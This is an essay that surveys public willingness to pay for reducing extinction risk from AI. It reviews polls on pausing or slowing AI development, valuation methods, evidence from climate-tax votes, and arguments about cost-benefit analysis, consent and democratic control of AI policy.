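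The correction is tiny when the payments are small. If averting each of two catastrophes is worth 1% of consumption, averting both is worth 1.98%. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.2% of a decade's consumption, so a government could add several such packages together without much error, but not payments as large as Growiec and Prettner's 87.5%.

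## What the public says and shows it would pay

Jones and other economists infer what people would pay to avoid extinction from their choices about ordinary dangers. Researchers can also ask people directly, or see what they do when they have to pay. The evidence comes in four kinds:

- People say that a danger worries them. This suggests they would listen to a proposal, but not that they would accept its cost.
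- People support a policy without hearing what it costs. This shows what they want the government to do if it is cheap enough.
- People support a policy after hearing its cost. This can put a figure on their willingness to pay, provided the question states both the cost and the risk reduction in numbers.
- People actually pay, for example by donating or by voting for a tax. This is the strongest evidence, although someone may pay little for reasons other than not caring.

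For existential risk, nearly all the evidence is about worry and about support for policies with no stated cost.

### How bad people think extinction would be

What people would pay to prevent extinction should depend on how much worse they think it is than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this with 2,507 people in Britain and the US. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. The participants also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

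The main experiment used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked this group whether the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than the difference between the last two. Someone who only counts deaths should say yes, because the first difference is four times as many deaths. But the survivors of an 80% catastrophe could rebuild, so someone who cares most about humanity's future should say no.

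The table shows the share of people who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Schubert and colleagues describe this as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
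| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering extinction would cause, and neglect what happens afterwards. People who work on existential risk may be unusual. Among those who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

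Most people might therefore pay only a little more to prevent extinction than to prevent a disaster that kills most of humanity, which would be closer to Shulman and Thornley's count of expected deaths than to the longtermist view. But a short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Answers to a survey about payment could differ considerably depending on whether it mentioned future generations, and it isn't obvious which version would be neutral.

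People also seem to care how long humanity lasts. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a population of one million lasting 300,000 years to a larger one that would end sooner.

### Where extinction ranks among other goals

People often call preventing extinction a top priority when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. In the first study, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a later study, 251 other Americans ranked eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and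 ahead of only transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority.

| | Median estimate of the risk | Median risk needed for top priority |
|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans | 5% | 30% |
| 143 Chinese | 15% | 40% |

Among the Americans, 71% said the risk of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for preventing it to be the highest priority. But 63% of the same group had agreed that it should be the highest priority, so at least a third gave both answers. Their answers to the general question are therefore a poor guide to what they would give up.

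The 30% figure is not the minimum risk at which people would pay something for prevention. A person can buy a smoke alarm without making fire her highest priority, and someone who ranks preventing extinction sixth might still support a large budget for it.

Two experiments tested whether people's priorities follow from how likely they think a risk is. In one, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Answering this question first lowered the median probability at which they said human extinction would deserve the highest priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But when they chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on issues such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more weight than the other participants did.

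In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% for the untrained participants, but the two groups gave extinction the same priority. This suggests that an estimate can change by more than half without affecting what people want society to do. The result isn't conclusive, because the training also taught people that an unlikely disaster can deserve attention if enough is at stake, which may have offset the effect of their lower estimates.

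The untrained participants leaned slightly towards other issues over extinction, while those in the experiment about the city leaned slightly towards extinction, on the same scale and with much the same list of issues. So even answers to direct trade-offs can differ between studies.

### Worry about AI and support for policies

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply before most of the events now in the news. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026.

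In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 American adults polled thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave that answer for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. People could rate every goal very important, so the figures show an order of preference but not how much innovation anyone would give up for control.

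People can also support a policy without worrying much about the danger. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. But 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% named it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Respondents didn't have to pay anything to support a pause, so even a slight worry could be enough for them to favour one.

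Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not. YouGov's polls, most of which left out the opposing view, had found 58–61% in favour. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 adults a one-sided question, which mentioned experts who had proposed stopping work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". About 67% were in favour and 16% opposed. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, similarly found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Some of the rise since 2023 may be a real change in opinion, but the wording also changed, so these polls don't show how much.

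The alternative offered affects people's answers even more than the wording does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with rules.

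These voters were probably looking for the cheapest policy that would make them feel safe. That is a sensible way to choose, but it means majority support for a ban doesn't show that a majority would pay what a ban costs.

### Trading speed for safety

Several polls present slower progress as a trade-off for safety. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults in a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if companies then developed the technology "more slowly". Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In an Axios Harris poll the same year, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

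The balance was similar after the alarming news of summer 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. A smaller majority, 55%, said slowing AI down would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

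The 2025 polls come closest to measuring what people would give up for safety, but "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade. Pollsters didn't tell respondents what they would lose, such as a medical treatment or a pay rise, or how much safer they would become. Someone could agree that safety is worth slower progress and still reject a ten-year delay. Gallup also didn't specify which rules it meant, and data security has little to do with extinction.

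Many people also want the US to slow AI down and to stay ahead of other countries, which may be incompatible. Gallup found that 79% considered it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults in which most people thought the US must develop AI faster than China but also wanted to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. The US can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough or if China slows down too. People who think neither is true would expect the US to lose its lead by slowing down, so a poll that doesn't mention this will overstate how many of them would accept a slowdown.

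### Surveys that ask for money

Economists have a method for finding out what people would pay for things that nobody sells. In contingent valuation, which *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) uses to value the Large Hadron Collider, researchers describe a hypothetical situation and ask people how they would act in it. A survey about extinction could work like this:

1. It states the baseline risk, for example a 2% chance of extinction this century.
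2. It describes a measure and the risk that would remain, for example 1.9%.
3. It says how people would pay, for example through a yearly tax on every household.
4. It asks whether the respondent would vote for the measure at a certain price, and gives different respondents different prices.

If 70% of people would vote for a measure at $50 a year, 50% at $200 and 20% at $1,000, the median willingness to pay is $200. In a related method called a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in price and in what they provide.

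Few surveys, if any, have used either method to ask what people would pay to lower the risk of human extinction, whether from AI or in general. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project on Americans' views of human extinction that started in May 2025, and calls the existing literature "scanty". Some people feared the collider would destroy the Earth, but *Willingness to pay for basic research* was about paying for the collider's research, not for protection from it.

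Researchers have applied both methods to animal extinction. Pannell Discussions (2022), an economics blog, describes a survey with 2,600 responses about 12 threatened Australian species, including the numbat and the Boggomoss snail. Respondents said what they would pay to move a species from almost certain extinction to a low risk of extinction over 20 years.

Pannell Discussions' earlier post *317. The worth of wildlife* (2019) describes a review of other surveys on animals. Average willingness to pay was $572 for charismatic species and $106 for the others, but a surprising number of the surveys never stated the probability of extinction if nobody intervened. The post argues that people can't give a meaningful answer without that baseline. The problem would be worse for a survey on AI, because experts' estimates of the baseline differ by orders of magnitude. Researchers could give different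 baselines to different groups, but respondents who didn't believe the figure they were given might answer using their own.

Laboratory experiments can use real money, although the stakes are much smaller. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with "extinction" risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10% and could spend resources to reduce them. If extinction occurred, the player lost all their accumulated bonus money. The paper reports that participants allocated their spending poorly. This is evidence about how well people handle repeated risks of losing everything, but because only a bonus was at stake, it can't show what they would pay to prevent human extinction.

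### Insensitivity to scope

Even a well-designed payment survey could fail to produce a usable price, because people often offer similar amounts for benefits of very different sizes, a problem called insensitivity to scope. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

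Suppose researchers found the same pattern for extinction. One group considers a measure that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and a second group considers one that lowers it by a full point. The average household would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger. For about 130 million American households, the prices are:

| Risk reduction | Payment per household | National total | Price per 0.01 points |
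|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $100 | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 point | $120 | $15.6 billion | $156 million |

A measure costing $1 billion per 0.01 points would be a bargain according to the first group's answers and more than six times too expensive according to the second's. The government could not tell which answers to use, and averaging them would make matters worse. Using the value of a statistical life avoids this problem only by assuming that a reduction 100 times as large is worth about 100 times as much.

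People may answer this way to express how much they care about a subject. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, respondents said what they would pay to deal with 16 threats to health or the environment. The average payments closely matched simple ratings of each threat's importance. Someone who considers extinction very important may name a sum that feels generous, such as $100, without calculating what it should buy.

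People in Coleman and colleagues' experiment showed a similar insensitivity when they said how high a risk would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as a city of a million. Someone who compared expected deaths, and required a 100% risk to the city, should therefore have required only a 0.0125% risk of human extinction. The median answer for extinction, from people who had just considered the city, was 9.5%, or 760 times as high. Comparing the two cases lowered people's answers, but only by about half.

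Insensitivity to scope can be reasonable. A respondent may doubt that any government could reduce the risk by a full percentage point, and offer to pay only for the reduction she expects. A family may also be unable to afford more, though $120 is too little for that to be the reason. Researchers can test for insensitivity by offering different reductions to different groups, and should be reluctant to calculate a price per point if the payments hardly differ.

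### What happened with climate change

For climate change, we can compare what people say they would pay with how they have voted on actual charges. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024 by Peter Andre and colleagues, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming.

Voters have often refused to pay less than that. In 2016, 59% of voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money through cuts to other taxes. In 2018, 57% rejected a carbon fee that would have started at $15 a tonne and paid for environmental projects. The fee would at first have cost a household with an income of $75,000 and emissions of 25 tonnes a year $375, or 0.5% of its income.

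Swiss voters also distinguished between a climate goal and its cost. In 2021, 51.6% rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and introduced one on flights. Two years later, 59% approved a law that set a net-zero emissions target for 2050 and offered subsidies but imposed no new taxes.

Washington's voters later accepted a charge on emissions. The state began selling permits to large polluters in 2023, which raised fuel prices, and in 2024 about 62% of voters voted to keep the system. People may accept a cost more easily once they are used to it and can see what the money pays for. They may also notice a charge on companies less than a tax on themselves.

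These votes are a reason to expect that support for slower AI would fall once people saw the cost on a bill, but they can't be used to estimate how much. Andre and colleagues surveyed people worldwide rather than Washington voters, and price wasn't the only reason voters had to object. Some environmental groups opposed the 2016 tax because of how it used the revenue, and oil companies spent heavily against the 2018 fee.

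Despair could further reduce willingness to pay. The German broadcaster DW, reporting on research into beliefs about the end of the world, says that people who feel there is no collective future are less likely to support policies such as higher taxes to cut emissions. A high estimate of extinction risk could have the same effect.

### What people pay now

Actual spending is far below what people say it should be. In Coleman and colleagues' first study, the median answers from 185 Americans were that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk and that it was spending 2%. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, when they answered, so these shares were about $11 trillion and $2 trillion a year.

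People who work on existential risk usually quote far smaller spending totals. Ord's highest figure for spending on AI risk in 2020 and NASA's spending on near-Earth objects in 2019 add up to $200 million, or about 0.0002% of world output. Philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to organisations that work on existential risk, but over many years. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million, or about £1.50 per person in the country, to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

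The size of the gap depends partly on which spending counts as reducing extinction risk. The world invests more than $1 trillion a year in clean energy, so a respondent who considered climate change an extinction risk could reasonably have guessed 2%. The 11% is also respondents' opinion about the world's money rather than their own. None of them had to say which taxes they would raise or which hospitals they would close. For a typical American household, 11% of income would be several thousand dollars a year.

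People might be willing to pay more to lower the risk than current spending suggests. Governments set most public budgets without asking voters about particular risks, and much of the private money comes from a few very rich donors, so it mainly reflects their priorities. Ordinary people also have little reason to donate individually. If every American household paid $100, the $13 billion raised might buy a noticeable reduction in risk. A household that gives $100 alone buys less than a hundred-millionth of that reduction, and it gets the same protection as its neighbours whether it gives or not. Someone who donates nothing might therefore still vote for a $100 tax that everyone has to pay.

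## Who bears the cost and whether they accept it

If most households voted for a $100 tax to lower the risk of extinction, the households that voted against it would have to pay too. Some of them might get less than $100 worth of safety for their money. A policy can therefore face three separate tests:

1. Its total benefits exceed its total costs.
2. Every group that pays gains more than it pays.
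3. The people who pay have agreed to do so.

Suppose a country of one million people is considering a ban on a dangerous kind of AI research. The ban would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which each person values at $1,000. It would cost each of the country's 10,000 AI researchers $50,000 in lost income.

| | Each of 990,000 other residents | Each of 10,000 researchers | Whole country |
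|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Lost income | $0 | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Net gain without compensation | $1,000 | −$49,000 | $500 million |
| Net gain if each other resident pays $500 to the researchers | $500 | $500 | $500 million |

The ban passes the first test easily but fails the second unless the other residents compensate the researchers. Even then it could fail the third, because a researcher might not believe the risk estimate or might not want to give up her work for money. People can also agree to a policy that leaves them worse off. A grandmother might vote for a tax that costs her more than her own safety is worth to her, because it also protects her grandchildren.

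Democracies usually settle for a majority or a vote by elected representatives, because one person could block any policy if agreement had to be unanimous. But majority support is weak evidence of consent when only a minority bears the cost. In this case, 99% of the residents could vote for a ban that doesn't compensate the other 1%, who would bear all of its cost.

### A policy that voters would keep

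Shulman and Thornley use the first test to argue for a policy that they think would also pass the third. They want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. They contrast this with a "strong longtermist policy", which assumes that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Since there could be an enormous number of future people, a government that accepted this premise would consider almost any sacrifice worthwhile for a tiny cut in existential risk.

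Such a government might pay researchers high salaries to stop working on risky technologies. It might build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently apart from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place.

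A government that relied on cost-benefit analysis would ask for much less, because it would value safety at what its citizens are willing to pay. American agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so they would only need to extend this practice to catastrophes.

A policy that is worth its cost to the average citizen may not be worth it to everyone. In the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, their package is worth about $1,960 to the average American and costs about $1,210. Someone with half the average income might value it at $980. She would lose if the government charged everyone the same amount, but gain if it charged in proportion to income.

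Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the strong longtermist one. Many of the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new diseases, also save the lives of people alive today, so they would be funded under a cost-benefit test anyway. Further measures would then achieve less because less risk would remain.

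They illustrate this with an engineered disease. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

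In this example, a government that bought only one measure would get two-thirds of the available risk reduction, which is not "almost as much". The claim holds only if cost-benefit analysis approves nearly all the powerful measures, and it might reject a long halt to AI development. On the earlier figures, a $50 trillion halt fails the test at a baseline risk of 2%, even though it would cut the risk by one percentage point, ten times what Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package in the cautious case.

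### Paying for refuges out of altruism

Some measures, such as refuges, would do little for people alive today. A refuge is a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save only a tiny share of the present population, so it would fail a test based on people's willingness to pay for their own safety. But it would have prevented an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

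Shulman and Thornley would base funding for refuges on altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that a cost-benefit analysis should count what people would pay to stop a government from violating those commitments, because such violations leave them worse off. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed rules on wheelchair access in 2010. It considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible, and noted that even a few pennies each would be enough to justify the rules.

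Economists have a reason to leave out some kinds of altruism when they count a policy's benefits. A voter who cares about her neighbour's gain from the policy presumably also cares about the tax he pays for it, so counting only the gain would overstate the policy's value. This reason doesn't apply to refuges, because future people would not pay for a shelter that the present generation builds.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. A survey might not settle the amount, because people might offer about the same for a small refuge as for a large one.

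Shulman and Thornley encourage longtermists to persuade people to give more, but not to press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens would pay. Otherwise, people may fear that longtermists would use power to impose heavy burdens, and may exclude longtermists from politics altogether. This is a practical reason for restraint as well as a moral one, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether longtermists were showing that restraint in private.

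### Whether present preferences should set the limit

Cost-benefit analysis may be a poor way to win the support that Shulman and Thornley want. Many voters find it boring or distasteful to put a price on lives, and politicians may respond better to an appeal on behalf of their grandchildren. But a government can still use cost-benefit analysis to decide which measures to fund, even if politicians defend those measures in other terms.

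A more serious objection is that political leaders sometimes have good reason to act before the public agrees. Campaigners against slavery did not treat existing opinion as a limit on what they could demand. People may also come to accept a cost after living with it, as voters in Washington state did with carbon permits. A government that never went beyond current willingness to pay might have missed that change, but it would also avoid policies that voters later repealed.

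Relying on present preferences may also give too little weight to people not yet born, who then count only as much as living people care about them. If their lives matter as much as ours, the amount the present generation would pay is probably too low. Shulman and Thornley's answer is mainly practical: a government that asks voters to pay too much will lose office and be unable to protect anyone.

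Someone can give future people's lives equal weight and still think there is a limit to the sacrifices a government may force one person to make for another. Most people already accept such a limit among people alive today. For example, few who think foreigners' lives matter as much as their compatriots' would let a government take half of everyone's income for foreign aid.

### Whether extinction deserves special priority

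Those who argue for asking people to sacrifice more to prevent extinction than to prevent other disasters usually assume that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test that assumption with economists' models of how many children people have. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the value of the future is proportional to the number of good lives in it.

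Their measure divides the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster would end or prevent by the percentage of the current population that it would kill. Extinction scores 1, because both percentages are 100. A disaster that kills half of humanity scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers, since most future people would live after the recovery. It scores 1 if the population is forever half of what it would otherwise have been.

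| Model of family size | After a disaster kills half the population | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms determine family size | The population stays at half its former path | 1 |
| Malthusian (natural resources limit population) | Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers | Close to 0 |
| Barro-Becker (parents weigh children against consumption) | Survivors earn higher wages, so time spent on children costs them more, and the population falls further | Above 1 |

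Only the Malthusian model supports the usual assumption, and economists generally consider it a poor account of modern societies, where people have had fewer children as they became richer. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro-Becker model, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people has a proportionally larger effect in the long run, and the score is highest for one that kills about 35%. A war could also have a permanent effect if it destroyed half the factories as well as half the people, because each survivor would then have as much capital as before and no economic reason to have more children.

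The same reasoning makes ordinary charity look extremely valuable. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and adding enough capital to keep the average unchanged costs another $40,000, so $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. This permanently raises the population by 0.0022 in 8 billion. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, that means 275 billion extra lives, over 1,000 times as many as one published estimate for spending $100 on biosecurity.

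Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this figure literally, since it assumes their model of family size holds forever. New technology could change how people reproduce, and evolution might favour larger families until natural resources limited the population again. Their ranking also assumes governments already divide their spending against different disasters in the way that is best for people alive today. If governments particularly neglect preventing extinction, an extra dollar spent on it could do more good than the ranking implies.

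The models nevertheless weaken the claim that concern for future people requires a special sacrifice to prevent extinction. If a disaster that kills a third of humanity would also permanently reduce the number of future people, preventing it benefits both living and future people, and the living have a selfish reason to pay for prevention.

### Why willing people may still not pay

People can be willing to pay for a safer world without anyone buying it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, calls this a missing market for survival in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury).

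Part of the problem is free riding, which means benefiting from something that others pay for. Suppose a worldwide disease-monitoring network costs $100 billion and is worth $30 billion to each of ten countries. No country would build it alone. If all ten shared the cost equally, each would pay $10 billion and gain a net $20 billion. But a country that expected the other nine to build it anyway would do better by paying nothing, and if enough countries reasoned that way, nobody would build it.

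A national government can prevent free riding among its own citizens by taxing them, but there is no world government to tax countries. Small countries have the least reason to act alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the US, so Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would be worth only about $130 billion to the British, even at the American value of a statistical life, and they would still benefit if the Americans bought it.

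Leigh points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the present generation for protecting them. In the example of the AI ban, the other residents could pay the researchers to accept it, but people born in 2200 can't send money back to today's taxpayers. Governments can borrow so that future people pay part of the cost, but those people will never have agreed to the debt.

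Leigh thinks politics also discourages prevention. Preventing a pandemic leaves a minister with no disaster to point to, so it is less visible than responding to a crisis every day. Individual voters also have little reason to study remote dangers that they can hardly affect. These incentives could explain why governments spend less on prevention than citizens would accept. But low spending doesn't prove that citizens want more, because some may doubt the risk or dislike the price.

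### Who should pay when someone creates the risk

Taxpayers can reasonably fund defence against asteroids because nobody causes them to approach Earth. AI companies, however, choose to create the risk and receive much of the profit. Leigh argues that markets reward developers more for making AI more capable than for making it safe, because rivals and future generations share the benefits of safety work.

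Suppose releasing an AI system would earn a company $100 billion, give its customers another $200 billion in benefits, and raise everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the added risk would cost Americans about $469 billion, so the release would do more harm than good. But if the company had 100,000 owners and staff, their share of that cost would be only $142 million, so they would have a strong incentive to go ahead.

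A government could correct this by charging the company for the risk in advance, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A charge of $469 billion would stop the release, but if the government put the extra risk at 0.001 points, the charge would be about $47 billion and the company would go ahead. The charge is therefore only as reliable as the risk estimate. A simpler rule would make developers pay for testing and safeguards, which the government can price more easily.

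Developers would pass some of these costs on to customers, but that is fairer than charging people who don't use the product. Taxpayers still have a reason to fund safety research that every company can use, since no single company would earn back the research's full value. The government could raise the money through a tax on developers, so that those creating the risk pay for more of the protection.

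Delaying AI harms people who neither created the risk nor profit from it. No later payment can compensate someone who dies a year before a cure arrives. A government might reduce this harm by slowing development of the most general AI systems while allowing medical ones. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, so regulators might have to revise such exemptions often.

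### Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic control

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. They want citizens' assemblies to debate policies meant to reduce existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve those policies before governments act. This proposal applies the third test directly.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who study existential risk are unlike the public they want to protect. Most of these researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the field's money comes from very rich donors. The field's most influential writers also define existential risk to include a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. A peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, though many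 citizens would presumably disagree.

Fear of extinction could also help governments justify taking dangerous powers. The US passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary voters to block extreme measures like this, and to refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects.

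Cremer and Kemp also expect larger and more varied groups to make better judgements, based partly on a mathematical result in which a diverse group solves problems better than a group of individually stronger problem solvers. That result may not hold for forecasting a technology nobody has built. Public caution can also be misplaced, and they mention complaints that citizens worry too much about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

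A vote also weighs people's preferences differently than cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose nine people would each pay $500 for a safety rule and one rich person would pay $10,000 to avoid it. The rule fails a cost-benefit test, because $10,000 is more than $4,500, but it wins a vote nine to one. Cost-benefit analysis gives rich people more influence because they can pay more, while a vote ignores how much each person stands to lose.

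An assembly could combine the two methods. Unlike respondents to most polls, its members could hear what a delay would cost, question experts about how much risk it would remove, and consider who would lose. But foreigners and future people would still have no vote, and a company might release a dangerous system before the assembly had finished. Cremer and Kemp don't explain how to get consent from a worldwide public in time.

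### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The disagreement over slowing AI development in 2026 is partly about how large the risk is and partly about who needs whose permission. Leigh supports closer scrutiny, or a slower pace, when developers use AI systems to design more capable ones. He fears a leading developer could move too far ahead for outsiders to check its work. He thinks such measures could be very valuable "even if they modestly delay capability gains", and he sees prudence as a way to preserve progress. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, raised the issue of consent when he accused AI companies of gambling with other people's lives.

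Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see restrictions as an unjustified limit on freedom that would probably increase the danger. Other opponents of slowing down want the US to stay ahead of its rivals, or expect advanced AI to bring cures that sick people can't wait for. In an older argument about a permanent halt, Bostrom holds, according to Cremer and Kemp, that we would lose so much by giving up technological development that doing so would itself be a catastrophe.

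The three tests can give different answers for the same delay. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and advanced AI would halve everyone's yearly risk of dying from other causes as soon as it arrived. The delay passes the first test if we count the lives of people alive today, because it needs to cut the risk by only 0.375 points to break even.

It fails the second test because old people would lose overall. A 30-year-old with a 0.15% chance of dying in a given year would give up less than a tenth of a percentage point of safety and gain a full point. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance would give up 2.5 points and gain one. People lose overall once their yearly risk of dying exceeds 2%, which Americans reach at around 70. Developers would also lose a year of profits, though people who work for them would share in the lower risk.

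The evidence on the third test is mixed. A majority of Americans told pollsters that slowing AI down would be good, but they weren't told what they would give up. Some 80-year-olds might accept the delay for their grandchildren's sake. A company might accept it if its rivals did too, but an agreement between American companies would still leave out foreign competitors. It would also leave out patients abroad, who would wait longer for treatment without having had a say.

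Going ahead without a delay also fails the third test, because most people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, and some will gain little from AI. Supporters of slowing down therefore say developers should get permission before they endanger everyone. Opponents say the state must first justify stopping people from doing lawful work.

Everyday examples don't settle whether people who create a risk must first get permission from those exposed to it. Drivers expose pedestrians to a tiny risk without asking each of them, but we would not let a driver take a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in town, however much he gained from the journey. AI developers have a good claim to proceed without special permission if the risk from AI is closer to that of ordinary driving, and a very poor one if it is closer to the risk to the whole town.
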